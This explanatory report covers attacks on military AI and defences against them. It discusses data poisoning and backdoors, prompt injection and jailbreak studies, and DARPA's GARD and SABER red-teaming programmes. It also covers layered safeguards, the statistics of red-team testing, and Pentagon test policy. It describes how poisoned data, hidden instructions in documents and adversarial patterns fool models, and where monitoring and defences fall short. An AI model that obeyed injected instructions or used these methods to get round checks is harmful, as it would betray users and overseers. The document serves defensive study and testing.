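Nine examples is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, and most developers could not train 50 large language models. The guarantee also doesn't help in the Modern War Institute's example, where an enemy paints a red star on all its tanks, because the star would appear in every part of the data and all 50 models would learn it.

That example also illustrates a theoretical limit. Without further assumptions, developers cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Nothing in the photographs shows whether the star is a trick or the way this army marks its tanks. If developers assume that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data, they can find the examples responsible, but a careful attacker might choose a weaker pattern. Once an attack is discovered, developers may be able to trace it to the poisoned examples if they kept the training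 data.

Differential privacy reduces leaks of training data by adding measured noise during training, which limits how much any single record can influence the model. An enemy can then learn little about whether a particular photograph was in the training set. But differential privacy has not reliably prevented attackers from inferring general facts, such as whether the set contains any pictures of a new weapon, and it does not stop them from copying the model.

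### Prompt injection

Developers train language models to give their own instructions priority over text in documents, and put markers around outside text so that the model can recognise it. They also use other models to screen inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues concluded in March 2025 that these measures don't give full protection, and that a screening model can fail on the same inputs as the model it screens.

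In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions). Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Commercial models have become better at resisting attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a web-browsing agent, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, if 100 of an analyst's captured files each contained an attack, about one should work. Anthropic's figure cannot be compared with the results of Nasr and colleagues, because the models, tasks and attackers were different.

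There is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger language models are not consistently more robust. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can bring out that behaviour. The proof doesn't establish how hard the prompt would be to find.

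The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires a new Pentagon security policy to cover threats including prompt injection and jailbreaks, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers assume some injections will succeed and limit what a compromised model can do.

### DARPA's GARD programme

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to produce better defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). When DARPA (2019) announced the programme, existing defences mostly protected against attacks their designers had defined in advance, and GARD was meant to develop defences against a broader range of attacks. It also aimed to build a theory of where models are vulnerable and identify the properties that make them robust, according to *GARD* (2022), a synopsis from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E.

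Much of what GARD made public was for testing defences. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a software testbed where researchers can try a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks that reveal training data. The library began outside GARD, which set out to develop it into a standard tool. ExecutiveGov (2021) also lists a public collection of images of physical patch attacks. One purpose of these tools was to help researchers evaluate their own defences without repeating the mistakes common in earlier evaluations.

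In March 2024, as the programme neared its planned end, DARPA's Matt Turek said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise patterns. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) reports that Turek also said DARPA had worked on algorithms with Google researchers and released open-source tools, which the office could adapt for military use.

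Turek gave no success rates for the defences, and "state-of-the-art" may mean only that they did better than weak alternatives. Giving tools to an office also falls short of installing a defence in a fielded weapon. On this evidence, GARD's clearest contribution to military use is a set of shared tools for testing whether a defence works. DARPA's later SABER programme focuses on attacking complete battlefield systems.

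### Are attacks still ahead?

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, quotes NIST's 2025 taxonomy as acknowledging that attacks are more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations. In the body of the taxonomy, which supports that judgement, Vassilev and colleagues write that most advances in defence are "empirical and limited in nature", adopted because they seem to work, without proof that they are secure. Resisting evasion without losing accuracy and protecting models against poisoning through the supply chain both remain open problems. The 2024 edition had already noted that there were many known privacy attacks but few reliable defences against them.

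Work published since March 2025 mostly confirms the judgement. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences for language models that others had found in defences for image recognition. Hu and colleagues' durable backdoors and Bunzel's figures for image models, both from 2026, also support the judgement. The low success rate of attacks in Anthropic's tests is a sign of progress, but Anthropic ran those attacks on its own model.

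The number of published attacks is a poor measure of danger, and the 2024 edition accepts that not all are practical enough to threaten real systems. Nearly all the tests of adversarial training and smoothing described here gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control of every pixel, so they are a better guide to how these defences would perform against an enemy who has captured the drone than against one who can only paint objects in its view.

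## Which defences can be built into the system around the model?

No defence inside a model stops every attack, so engineers also have to design the rest of the system to stay safe when an enemy fools the model. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* distinguishes securing an AI model from securing the whole system, and argues that a resilient model alone does not make the system reliable in use.

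Designers can take each answer the model can give, assume an enemy chose it, and trace what would happen next. If a drone's recogniser reports a tank that isn't there, the drone might attack at once, wait for its pilot's approval, or check with another sensor. If the recogniser misses a real tank, an analyst may stop looking at that field. Designers have to consider both mistakes, because a safeguard against false targets can make it easier to hide real ones.

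### Independent sensors

Suppose a drone carries a camera and a radar, each with its own model, and an attack fools each 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack fools both 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But failures are often not independent. If fooling one sensor makes the other 80% likely to fail, the attack fools both 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the time, and the second sensor stops only a fifth of the attacks that fool the first.

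Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real targets when nobody is attacking. If each sensor detects 90% of real targets and their misses are independent, both detect only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The alternative is to report a target when either sensor detects one. The table compares the two rules, with the figures for linked failures in brackets.

| Rule for reporting a target | Attack creates a false target | Attack hides a real target | Real targets detected with no attack |
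|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Both must agree | 9% (24%) | 51% (36%) | 81% |
| Either is enough | 51% (36%) | 9% (24%) | 99% |

The 51% is the chance that the attack fools at least one sensor, 1 − 0.7 × 0.7. If the system requires both sensors to agree, an enemy who wants to hide has to fool only one, so adding the second sensor helps the enemy. A designer could let either sensor alert a person but require both to agree before the drone may fire. In this example, the sensors would disagree about 18% of real targets on an ordinary day, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

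Two cameras are likely to fail together if their models were trained on similar images. A camera and a radar respond to different physical properties, but camouflage that works against both is already on sale in China. The only way to find out how often two sensors fail together is to attack both at once and count the joint failures.

### Limits on what the model can trigger

Engineers can place an ordinary program between the model and anything dangerous, and give the program rules that the model cannot change. A commander might allow a drone to attack only inside a marked area, during a certain hour, and only once. If an enemy paints a civilian lorry outside the area so that the model identifies it as a tank, the drone will not fire. The program depends on accurate information, though, and a false satellite-navigation signal could make it place the lorry inside the area.

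The same approach works for language models. If an assistant can read captured documents but cannot send messages, an instruction hidden in one of them cannot make it email information to the enemy, though it could still make it write a misleading summary. The software can also withhold documents the user is not cleared to see before the model reads them, which is safer than asking the model to keep a secret. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that the output of an AI system should in general have the same classification as the data that went in. This rule is blunt, since one secret page makes a whole summary secret, but it does not depend on the model's judgement.

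Limits of this kind do little against an enemy who wants to hide, because a model that misses a tank triggers no action for the program to block.

### Human checks and the time they need

Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, although the Atlantic Council ranks people as the most vulnerable part of military AI. A person who sees only the model's label and score can add little protection. If an attack fools the model 30% of the time and the analyst accepts 80% of the false targets it reports, the analyst still approves a false target 24% of the time, the same rate as with two closely linked sensors. To catch more of these errors, the analyst needs evidence that has not passed through the model, such as the original image, a radar reading or a patrol's report.

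The analyst also needs time to check each target. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran in 2026. If a careful check took one analyst 15 minutes, checking them all would take 85 hours, the work of about eleven people on eight-hour shifts. If analysts rejected two candidates for every one they approved, it would take 32 people. The 15 minutes is a guess, but even if each check took an hour, a large armed force could find the staff for planned strikes. Checking is much harder when a target is moving or when a hundred candidates appear at once.

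The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system has to decide before anyone fires whether to switch the system on and in which directions it may fire while friendly infantry are nearby.

### Fallback, monitoring and retraining

A fallback mode is what a system does once the crew stops trusting the model or the system's own checks flag it as unreliable. A surveillance drone can return control to its pilot or fly home. An active protection system has no harmless option, because holding fire lets the rocket through and firing at nothing may injure nearby soldiers. Its designers could give it a simpler rule based only on the speed and direction of whatever the radar detects.

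An enemy may also try to trigger the fallback. If a certain pattern on a roof makes every drone turn for home, the enemy can stop the drones cheaply by painting that pattern. The system therefore has to remain partly useful in fallback, and crews have to practise using it that way often enough to manage without the model.

To decide when to fall back, operators need a way to notice that the model is going wrong. The data guidance advises them to monitor inputs and outputs, and gives a rule of thumb for interpreting changes. Gradual change is probably data drift, in which the world has moved away from what the model learned, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. The rule is less reliable in war. The first snow of winter can change every image overnight without any attack, and a patient enemy can poison the training data slowly, as in the attacks on industrial detectors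 that retrain on readings from the plant.

Monitoring can show that a model is reporting fewer vehicles than last week, but not whether the vehicles have left or the enemy has repainted them. Courtney notes that a Pentagon test manual already requires programme managers to be able to detect and respond to changes in a fielded system's performance, and recommends automatic monitoring with joint reviews every three months. Three months is a long time between reviews if the enemy is changing its paint every few weeks.

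Once operators know about a new disguise, they can collect pictures of it, retrain the model, and test it on both the new disguise and the old ones, in case retraining has made it worse at recognising the old ones. The agencies advise checking the model again each time it takes in new data. Operators also need to keep the old version in case the new one fails. The slowest step may be getting permission to use the new version. A crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon, but Courtney reports that authorising software to run on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

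### Secrecy about the model

Secrecy delays an attacker somewhat. In RAND's experiment on small images, hiding the model's design and training data preserved only ten points of accuracy, but the attacker had advantages that a real enemy often lacks. Hiding the rules around the model may help more, because an enemy who doesn't know which sensors must agree, or at what threshold, cannot easily rehearse an attack.

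A force can also issue different models to different units, so that one captured drone does not reveal them all. Because an attack built against one model can also work on others, this would slow an enemy down without stopping it. Secrecy also means that fewer outside researchers can look for weaknesses. Sensible designers assume that the enemy will eventually learn how the model works, and treat any delay as an extra benefit.

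### Official guidance on design and data

British, American and allied cyber security agencies have published guidance for different stages of a system's life. Guidelines led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA in November 2023 cover secure design, development, deployment and operation, mainly for companies that build AI systems. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is for organisations that run systems someone else has built. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the May 2025 guidance on data builds on the April 2024 document. The intended readers of the data guidance include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

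All three address security across the whole life cycle and rely heavily on ordinary cyber security, such as access controls and encryption. The data guidance recommends that developers plan protection at the design stage. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by ExecutiveGov, similarly requires "secure-by-design, robust and resilient AI systems" for national security.

The data guidance is the most specific about poisoning. Two of its main tools are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel of a picture produces a different code. A digital signature combines the hash with a secret key, so that anyone can check who approved the file and whether it has changed since. The agencies recommend the following:

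1. Whoever publishes a dataset attaches a hash to every item, and whoever downloads it discards items that no longer match.
2. The owner signs the original data, and anyone who changes the data signs the change.
3. A ledger records every change, and nobody can delete or rewrite an entry.
4. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

The first measure blocks an attack in which someone buys an expired web domain that a dataset points to and replaces the pictures there. The agencies estimate that controlling enough of a dataset to poison it this way costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some.

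Hashes offer less protection for Wikipedia data. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot and the original will already contain the poison. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest copying the pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. For text and pictures gathered from the open web, which no one curates, they suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites.

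The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. For language models, this now looks like a poor defence, because Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that the amount of clean text made little difference. The agencies call filtering out poison at web scale "a best-effort endeavor".

A record of a file's history cannot show whether the scene in front of the camera was staged to deceive. If an enemy paints a red star on its tanks, every photograph of them will still have a valid signature and an accurate record of its origin. If someone later becomes suspicious of the stars, the developers can use the record to find every picture that came from the same place and retrain the model without those pictures.

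### A bill of materials for AI

In a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's April 2026 acquisition symposium, Courtney proposes collecting such records in a seven-part AI bill of materials that would accompany every model one military service passes to another.

| Part | What it records | How it could help after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Design, origin, performance, known biases, robustness | Shows where testers expected the model to work |
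| Data card | Sources, coverage, labelling and gaps in the training and test data | Shows whether a suspect source reached the model |
| Training history | Settings, computers used, saved intermediate versions | Points to a clean version to return to |
| Ready-made components | Outside models, their origins and licences | Shows which systems share a compromised model |
| Software list | Libraries, frameworks and other programs the model needs | Shows which systems contain a newly found flaw |
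| Security test results | What red teams tried and what happened | Shows whether anyone had tested for this attack |
| Rights | What the government may do with each component | Shows whether the military may change the model itself |

The proposal extends the Pentagon's existing policies on software bills of materials, which a congressional statement quoted by Courtney says should also apply to AI where feasible. Suppliers of closed commercial models may be reluctant to fill in the data card and the training history. In that case, the agencies' data guidance suggests asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. However, a supplier could truthfully certify this even if the model had an undiscovered backdoor.

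The bill of materials would also be valuable to an enemy, because its sixth part lists attacks that worked. A military would have to protect it as carefully as it protects the model.

A signature on the finished model lets a unit confirm that it received the version the testers approved. If engineers compress the model to fit on a drone, somebody has to test and sign the compressed version too. The check also relies on ordinary code in the machine that performs it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers using an AI model found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that verifies software before running it. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware.

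A military that uses a commercial model over a network never receives the model file, so it cannot check the file's signature. The supplier, or an intruder on the supplier's server, could substitute another model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that addresses this by producing a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but producing the reply with its proof takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics chip as producing the reply alone. That might be acceptable for a few critical questions or occasional spot checks. The proof would not reveal a backdoor in the model, because it only shows which model generated the reply.

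### Proofs about the surrounding software

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification firm, published machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI's growing ability to find and exploit bugs. The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, then proved the statement. Rocq, a proof checker, verified every proof, so their correctness does not depend on trusting Claude.

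EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 points at which a test program calls into a library. They establish that the program will finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Tests can try only some of those inputs, and the difference can matter in practice. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one of the bugs that came to light was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and proved the corrected versions.

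The project took a few weeks. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The seL4 team proved that the code does what its specification requires, not only that it doesn't crash. Even so, AI has made proofs of this kind practical for far more software.

In a military recogniser, an image decoder opens each picture before the model sees it. If the decoder contains a memory error, an enemy might be able to take over the computer with a specially made image file. A proof that the decoder has no memory errors can rule this attack out, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading a valid image. A photograph of a truck painted with zebra stripes is a normal file, so the decoder opens it correctly and the recogniser may still miss the truck.

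The proofs also assume that the program runs as a single thread on RISC-V, one family of processors, and they use a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A force that runs the same library on another processor would need a new proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that anyone who relies on the result has to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles approves of proving facts about the compiled program, because this removes the need to trust the compiler, but objects to calling any software "formally verified" without stating which properties the proof covers.

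That objection is even stronger for trained models. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. It is easy to specify that a decoder never crashes, but nobody can write down in logic which of all possible pictures show a tank, which is why engineers train a model to recognise them. The available proofs about image recognisers show only that the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly.

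The most useful part of a weapon to prove correct may be the small program that limits the model. Engineers can specify exactly what it must do, which is to block any command to fire unless both sensors report a target and the position lies inside the permitted area. A proof that it does this would hold however badly an enemy fooled the model, but it would not protect against an enemy who fooled both sensors or falsified the position.

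### What hardening costs

Nobody has published a good overall estimate of what these measures cost. Courtney's paper gives no cost figures for its proposals, which include new data infrastructure and a joint certification board, and lists this as a limitation. The burden varies greatly with platform size. A command post has space and electricity for extra sensors, computers and staff, and a successful deception there could affect hundreds of strikes. On a small drone, every gram of radar or thermal camera takes the place of battery or explosive.

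An invented example shows how this can count against hardening. A plain drone costs 10 units and one with a second sensor costs 15, so a budget of 300 buys 30 plain drones or 20 hardened ones. Either type destroys an undisguised target 40% of the time. Disguise defeats the plain drone in 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have succeeded, and the hardened one in 20%. If a share q of the targets are disguised, the expected numbers destroyed are

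plain: 30 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.7q)

hardened: 20 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.2q)

With no disguises, the plain drones destroy 12 targets and the hardened ones 8. Both types destroy the same number when q is about 59%, so the second sensor is worth buying only if the enemy disguises most of its vehicles. The threshold would be higher if the sensor's extra weight shortened the drone's range.

The calculation counts only targets destroyed, not people killed by mistake. A drone that chooses its own targets may need a second sensor, or a pilot's approval, even if it then destroys fewer vehicles per dollar. Approval requires a working radio link, which jamming can cut, and a moving target may escape while the drone waits.

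Several measures add almost no weight. A cheap drone can carry a fixed limit on where it may attack, accept only signed updates, and send back pictures for retraining while its link works. These measures still need people and organisation to support them. If the only person who can sign an update is unavailable, the unit at the front has to fly with the old model or switch off the signature check.

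## How is resistance to attack tested before a system is fielded?

Testers measure a system's reliability by running it in the conditions it will probably meet in service and counting its mistakes, which gives an average error rate. A recogniser that mislabels one picture in 10,000 would do very well on this test. But an enemy who works out what was unusual about that picture can reproduce that feature on every vehicle, and the recogniser may then fail every time. Testing resistance to attack therefore means searching for the worst result an opponent could cause, though testers cannot try every attack.

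### What sixty failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team attacks a recogniser 60 times and fails every time. If each attack had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 60 independent failures would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that these attacks succeed less than about 5% of the time. When no attack succeeds, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials. If one of the 60 attacks succeeds, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

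Whether a 5% attack success rate is low enough depends on how the military uses the system. At the American pace in Iran of about 340 targets a day, an enemy who attacked the recogniser every time would cause about 17 mistakes a day.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Sixty passes over the same painted truck on one afternoon share the paint, the truck and the light, so they may provide no more evidence than ten independent trials. Ten failed attacks would show only that the attack's success rate is below about 26%.

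The result also covers only the kinds of attack the team tried, and it covers some of those better than others. Suppose the team tries six kinds, ten times each. Five never work and the sixth works 10% of the time. There is a 35% chance that all ten attempts with the sixth kind fail, in which case the team reports a success rate below 5%, even though an enemy who uses only that kind will succeed 10% of the time.

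An enemy may also be able to test attacks in advance. If one pattern in 200 fools the recogniser, a team that tries 60 patterns at random has a 74% chance of finding none that works. An enemy who captures a drone and tries 1,000 patterns in a workshop has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then paint it on every truck. A red team should therefore search for its best attack first, as the enemy would, and count trials only after that. One repeatable success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but the team cannot rule out a weakness however many attempts fail.

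### A red-team exercise, step by step

The Pentagon already has a routine for cyber red teams. They work out what the system has to withstand and where an attacker could get in, look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation, and then attack as an enemy would. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, proposed the same sequence for AI. Nathaniel Bastian is the Army lieutenant colonel in charge of SABER, a DARPA programme to build a model AI red team. For a drone that looks for trucks, an exercise might go like this:

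1. The red team and the future users agree on a threat model, which sets out who the enemy is, what it wants and what it can reach. An army that wants to hide its trucks can paint them, but may have no way into the supplier's servers.
2. They decide how much the team may know. It might get the model's parameters, or only the chance to send in pictures and see the answers.
3. Testers measure how often the drone finds trucks when nobody is attacking. Without this baseline, they could mistake an ordinary miss for a successful attack.
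4. The team looks for ways in. Bastian lists eight, including staging a scene that will end up in the training data, corrupting the link from a sensor, and placing a trigger in front of the finished system.
5. The team builds attacks, tries them on a substitute model and keeps the best.
6. The drone flies over painted and unpainted trucks in random order, and its operators don't know which are which. Testers record how often the drone misses a truck, whether the operators notice, and what each attack cost.
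7. The developers get the results and repair the system.
8. The team repeats the attacks that worked, then designs new ones with knowledge of the repair. Testers also repeat the baseline, in case the repair has made the drone worse at finding unpainted trucks.

The new attacks in step 8 are necessary, though developers may be tempted to skip them. A model retrained on the red team's own pattern will probably pass a retest with that pattern, but this is little evidence that it will resist a different one. Most of the 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested failed once the attackers adapted to them.

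### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* announced SABER in March 2025 as a single 24-month programme. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme was needed because nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to systems on the battlefield were "largely unknown".

SABER's red team combines physical tricks, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. Jamming or hacking counts only if it disrupts the AI. The programme has two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first exercise, a self-driving vehicle crosses rough ground and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control, and the red team tries to make it fail.

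DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money it takes to produce the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to a quarter of normal, R rises to 2.4, an increase of 20%. DARPA's targets for the last three experiments are increases in R of 10%, 20% and 40% over the first.

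The red team could also reach 2.4 by preparing the original attack in half the time, without slowing the vehicle any further. So a rising R shows that the red team is improving, but a buyer who wants to know how safe the vehicle is needs to see P by itself, for each kind of attack. For the drone exercise, Bastian gives the red team's measure as the rate of failed missions. Taken literally, that would lower R whenever more missions failed, so DARPA presumably means the success rate under attack.

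In other respects, the design addresses several weaknesses of earlier research. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes planned experiments at four levels of access to the model, from full knowledge to "hidden-box", which presumably means no access. The red team must consider several sensors at once, and each event lasts at least seven days. The team may also poison data, though there is no guarantee that the developers will train on it. Generative AI is outside SABER's scope, as is making the systems more robust, although the red team will share its findings.

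In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that the first four months would be spent on planning. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February 2026. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the schedule began in February 2026, the vehicle exercise should end around March 2027 and the drone exercise around the end of 2027.

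DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER so far. It may never publish many, because the programme is secret-level and DARPA has to approve every publication.

Little is public about other American military red teams that attack AI. In March 2025, Bastian told prospective contractors that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. He said the Pentagon lacked suitable tools, tested procedures, a range to practise on, and rules for accrediting AI red teams. He was arguing for his own programme, but nothing on the public record shows he was wrong. Researchers, including a team at RAND, ran the field tests of patches, and DARPA's earlier GARD programme mainly produced software for testing defences.

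### The Pentagon's test manual

Three months before Bastian described these gaps, the Pentagon had begun requiring attacks on AI in some of its tests. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which checks whether it can survive enemy action and destroy its targets. For AI, live fire testing includes cyber and electronic attack.

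The manual divides the work into three stages:

1. **Data.** The programme identifies the data for training and testing, and documents its history, quality and limits.
2. **Model.** Testers examine the trained model by itself, including its accuracy, bias and stability.
3. **Whole system.** Testers examine the model together with its sensors, computers and users. They have to consider whether compressing the model for a smaller device has changed it, which could help to expose a model that behaves badly only after compression.

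Courtney, who proposed the AI bill of materials, leaves out the data stage and splits the last stage in two, so his stages are model, systems integration and operational testing.

The data stage includes a safeguard against models that do well only on familiar pictures. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and measure it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. None of its examples appear in the other three sets, and some differ from anything in training. If developers could see this set, they might adjust the model to suit it, even without meaning to.

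Independent data makes a reliability test more trustworthy, but the test still doesn't measure resistance to an opponent. The fourth set can show how the model performs in unexpected conditions such as snow, whereas a red team chooses its pictures after studying this particular model.

Testers can combine their findings in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Safety engineers used such arguments long before the Pentagon applied them to AI. Courtney quotes a definition from the Pentagon's developmental test office, which also issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The term "assurance case" never appears in the guidebook, though Courtney writes as if the concept were part of it.

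An assurance case for the truck-finding drone might claim that the drone is fit to alert an analyst in the desert by day. The evidence could be its accuracy on the testers' own pictures, the red team's success rate at each level of access, and a trial in which operators switched to the fallback mode. The case would not cover use in snow or a drone that fires by itself. Courtney reports that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough and which attacks to include. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts aircraft engine faults and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's case.

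### Can a system pass and still be open to attack?

Courtney argues that a model could pass the tests of how it handles unfamiliar inputs and still fail against a deliberate attack, because security and operational testing are separate. The 2026 defence authorisation act ordered a security framework for AI, while a separate manual governs testing, and nothing connects the two. The Pentagon might therefore field systems that are, in his words, "operationally competent yet adversarially fragile". He calls this the most urgent integration problem facing the people who buy military AI.

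He supports this by claiming that neither the act's security provisions nor the manual requires red-teaming as a formal phase of model testing. He is right about the model stage. The manual lists performance under adversarial attack among the things that testing at that stage "may include", so testers can leave it out.

Courtney does not mention the manual's paragraph on live fire testing, under which such testing "must" include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, evasion, extraction, and interrogation (querying a model to get information out of it). Elsewhere, the manual requires test plans to account for malicious data poisoning. As written, these rules require a system that goes through live fire testing to face attacks on its AI, so the two tracks are less separate than Courtney suggests.

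The gap he describes still exists, but for other reasons. The manual does not set a minimum number of trials, the attacker's level of access or a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks, so a programme could comply by trying one weak patch a few times. The manual also does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The Pentagon intends to update it when test methods for these mature. Until then, a language model that summarises captured documents falls outside both the manual and SABER.

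Courtney proposes that no AI programme leave the model stage until testers have tried poisoning, evasion, extraction and tampering with ready-made parts, plus prompt injection for generative systems. The results would go into the model's documentation, next to its accuracy. This would catch some weaknesses while they are easy to repair. Testers would still need to attack the finished system, because commercial cars resisted most of the stickers that had fooled research models, and a model that passes by itself may fail when paired with a different camera.

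A gate also needs a standard for passing. If it requires only that a test take place, a programme in a hurry has an incentive to choose easy attacks. Courtney would match the effort to the risk, with the full process for weapons and targeting, 15 days for tools such as intelligence aids, and 72 hours of automated checks for chatbots and other office software. Automated checks mostly repeat known attacks, so a pass would be weak evidence that a system can resist an opponent who adapts. The 72-hour route is reasonable for a chatbot that only drafts routine letters, but not for one that also reads outside email and can send messages.

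### Who does the testing?

Red-teaming needs a lot of time on the range. If a crew completes ten independent runs a day, a seven-day event yields 70 runs, enough to bring the limit for one kind of attack below 5%. Doing the same for six kinds of attack would take about five weeks, and much of the testing would have to be repeated after a repair. SABER plans eight events, totalling at least 56 days in the field, to examine two systems.

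The services' test agencies run operational tests. DOT&E, the operational test office that wrote the manual, oversees the tests for programmes on its oversight list and must approve any departure from the manual for those programmes. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified this by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which it said hindered rapid deployment of the best systems.

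The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and recovered to 45 by September 2025. It lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. But its cyber assessment programme, probably the unit closest to this kind of work, fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

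The oversight list shrank by about a third in a year, from 265 programmes to 173. Some programmes left for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But authorised civilian posts fell by almost two thirds, so each remaining employee has more to cover. Staff told GAO they were overseeing programmes in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, one of the four skills that SABER combines. Staff also lost access to central test data for about two months when the Pentagon halted a support contract. Of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding, only 15 were on the list in February 2026, and staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid testing.

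GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it found no confirmed case. Much of its evidence comes from what the remaining staff said about their own workload, and it did not examine AI separately. In its fiscal year 2025 report, the office, writing as DOT&E, said the Pentagon must invest in recruiting and keeping people skilled in AI and cyber operations. The manual requires every programme's test team to include experts in AI or autonomy, which assumes that such people are available.

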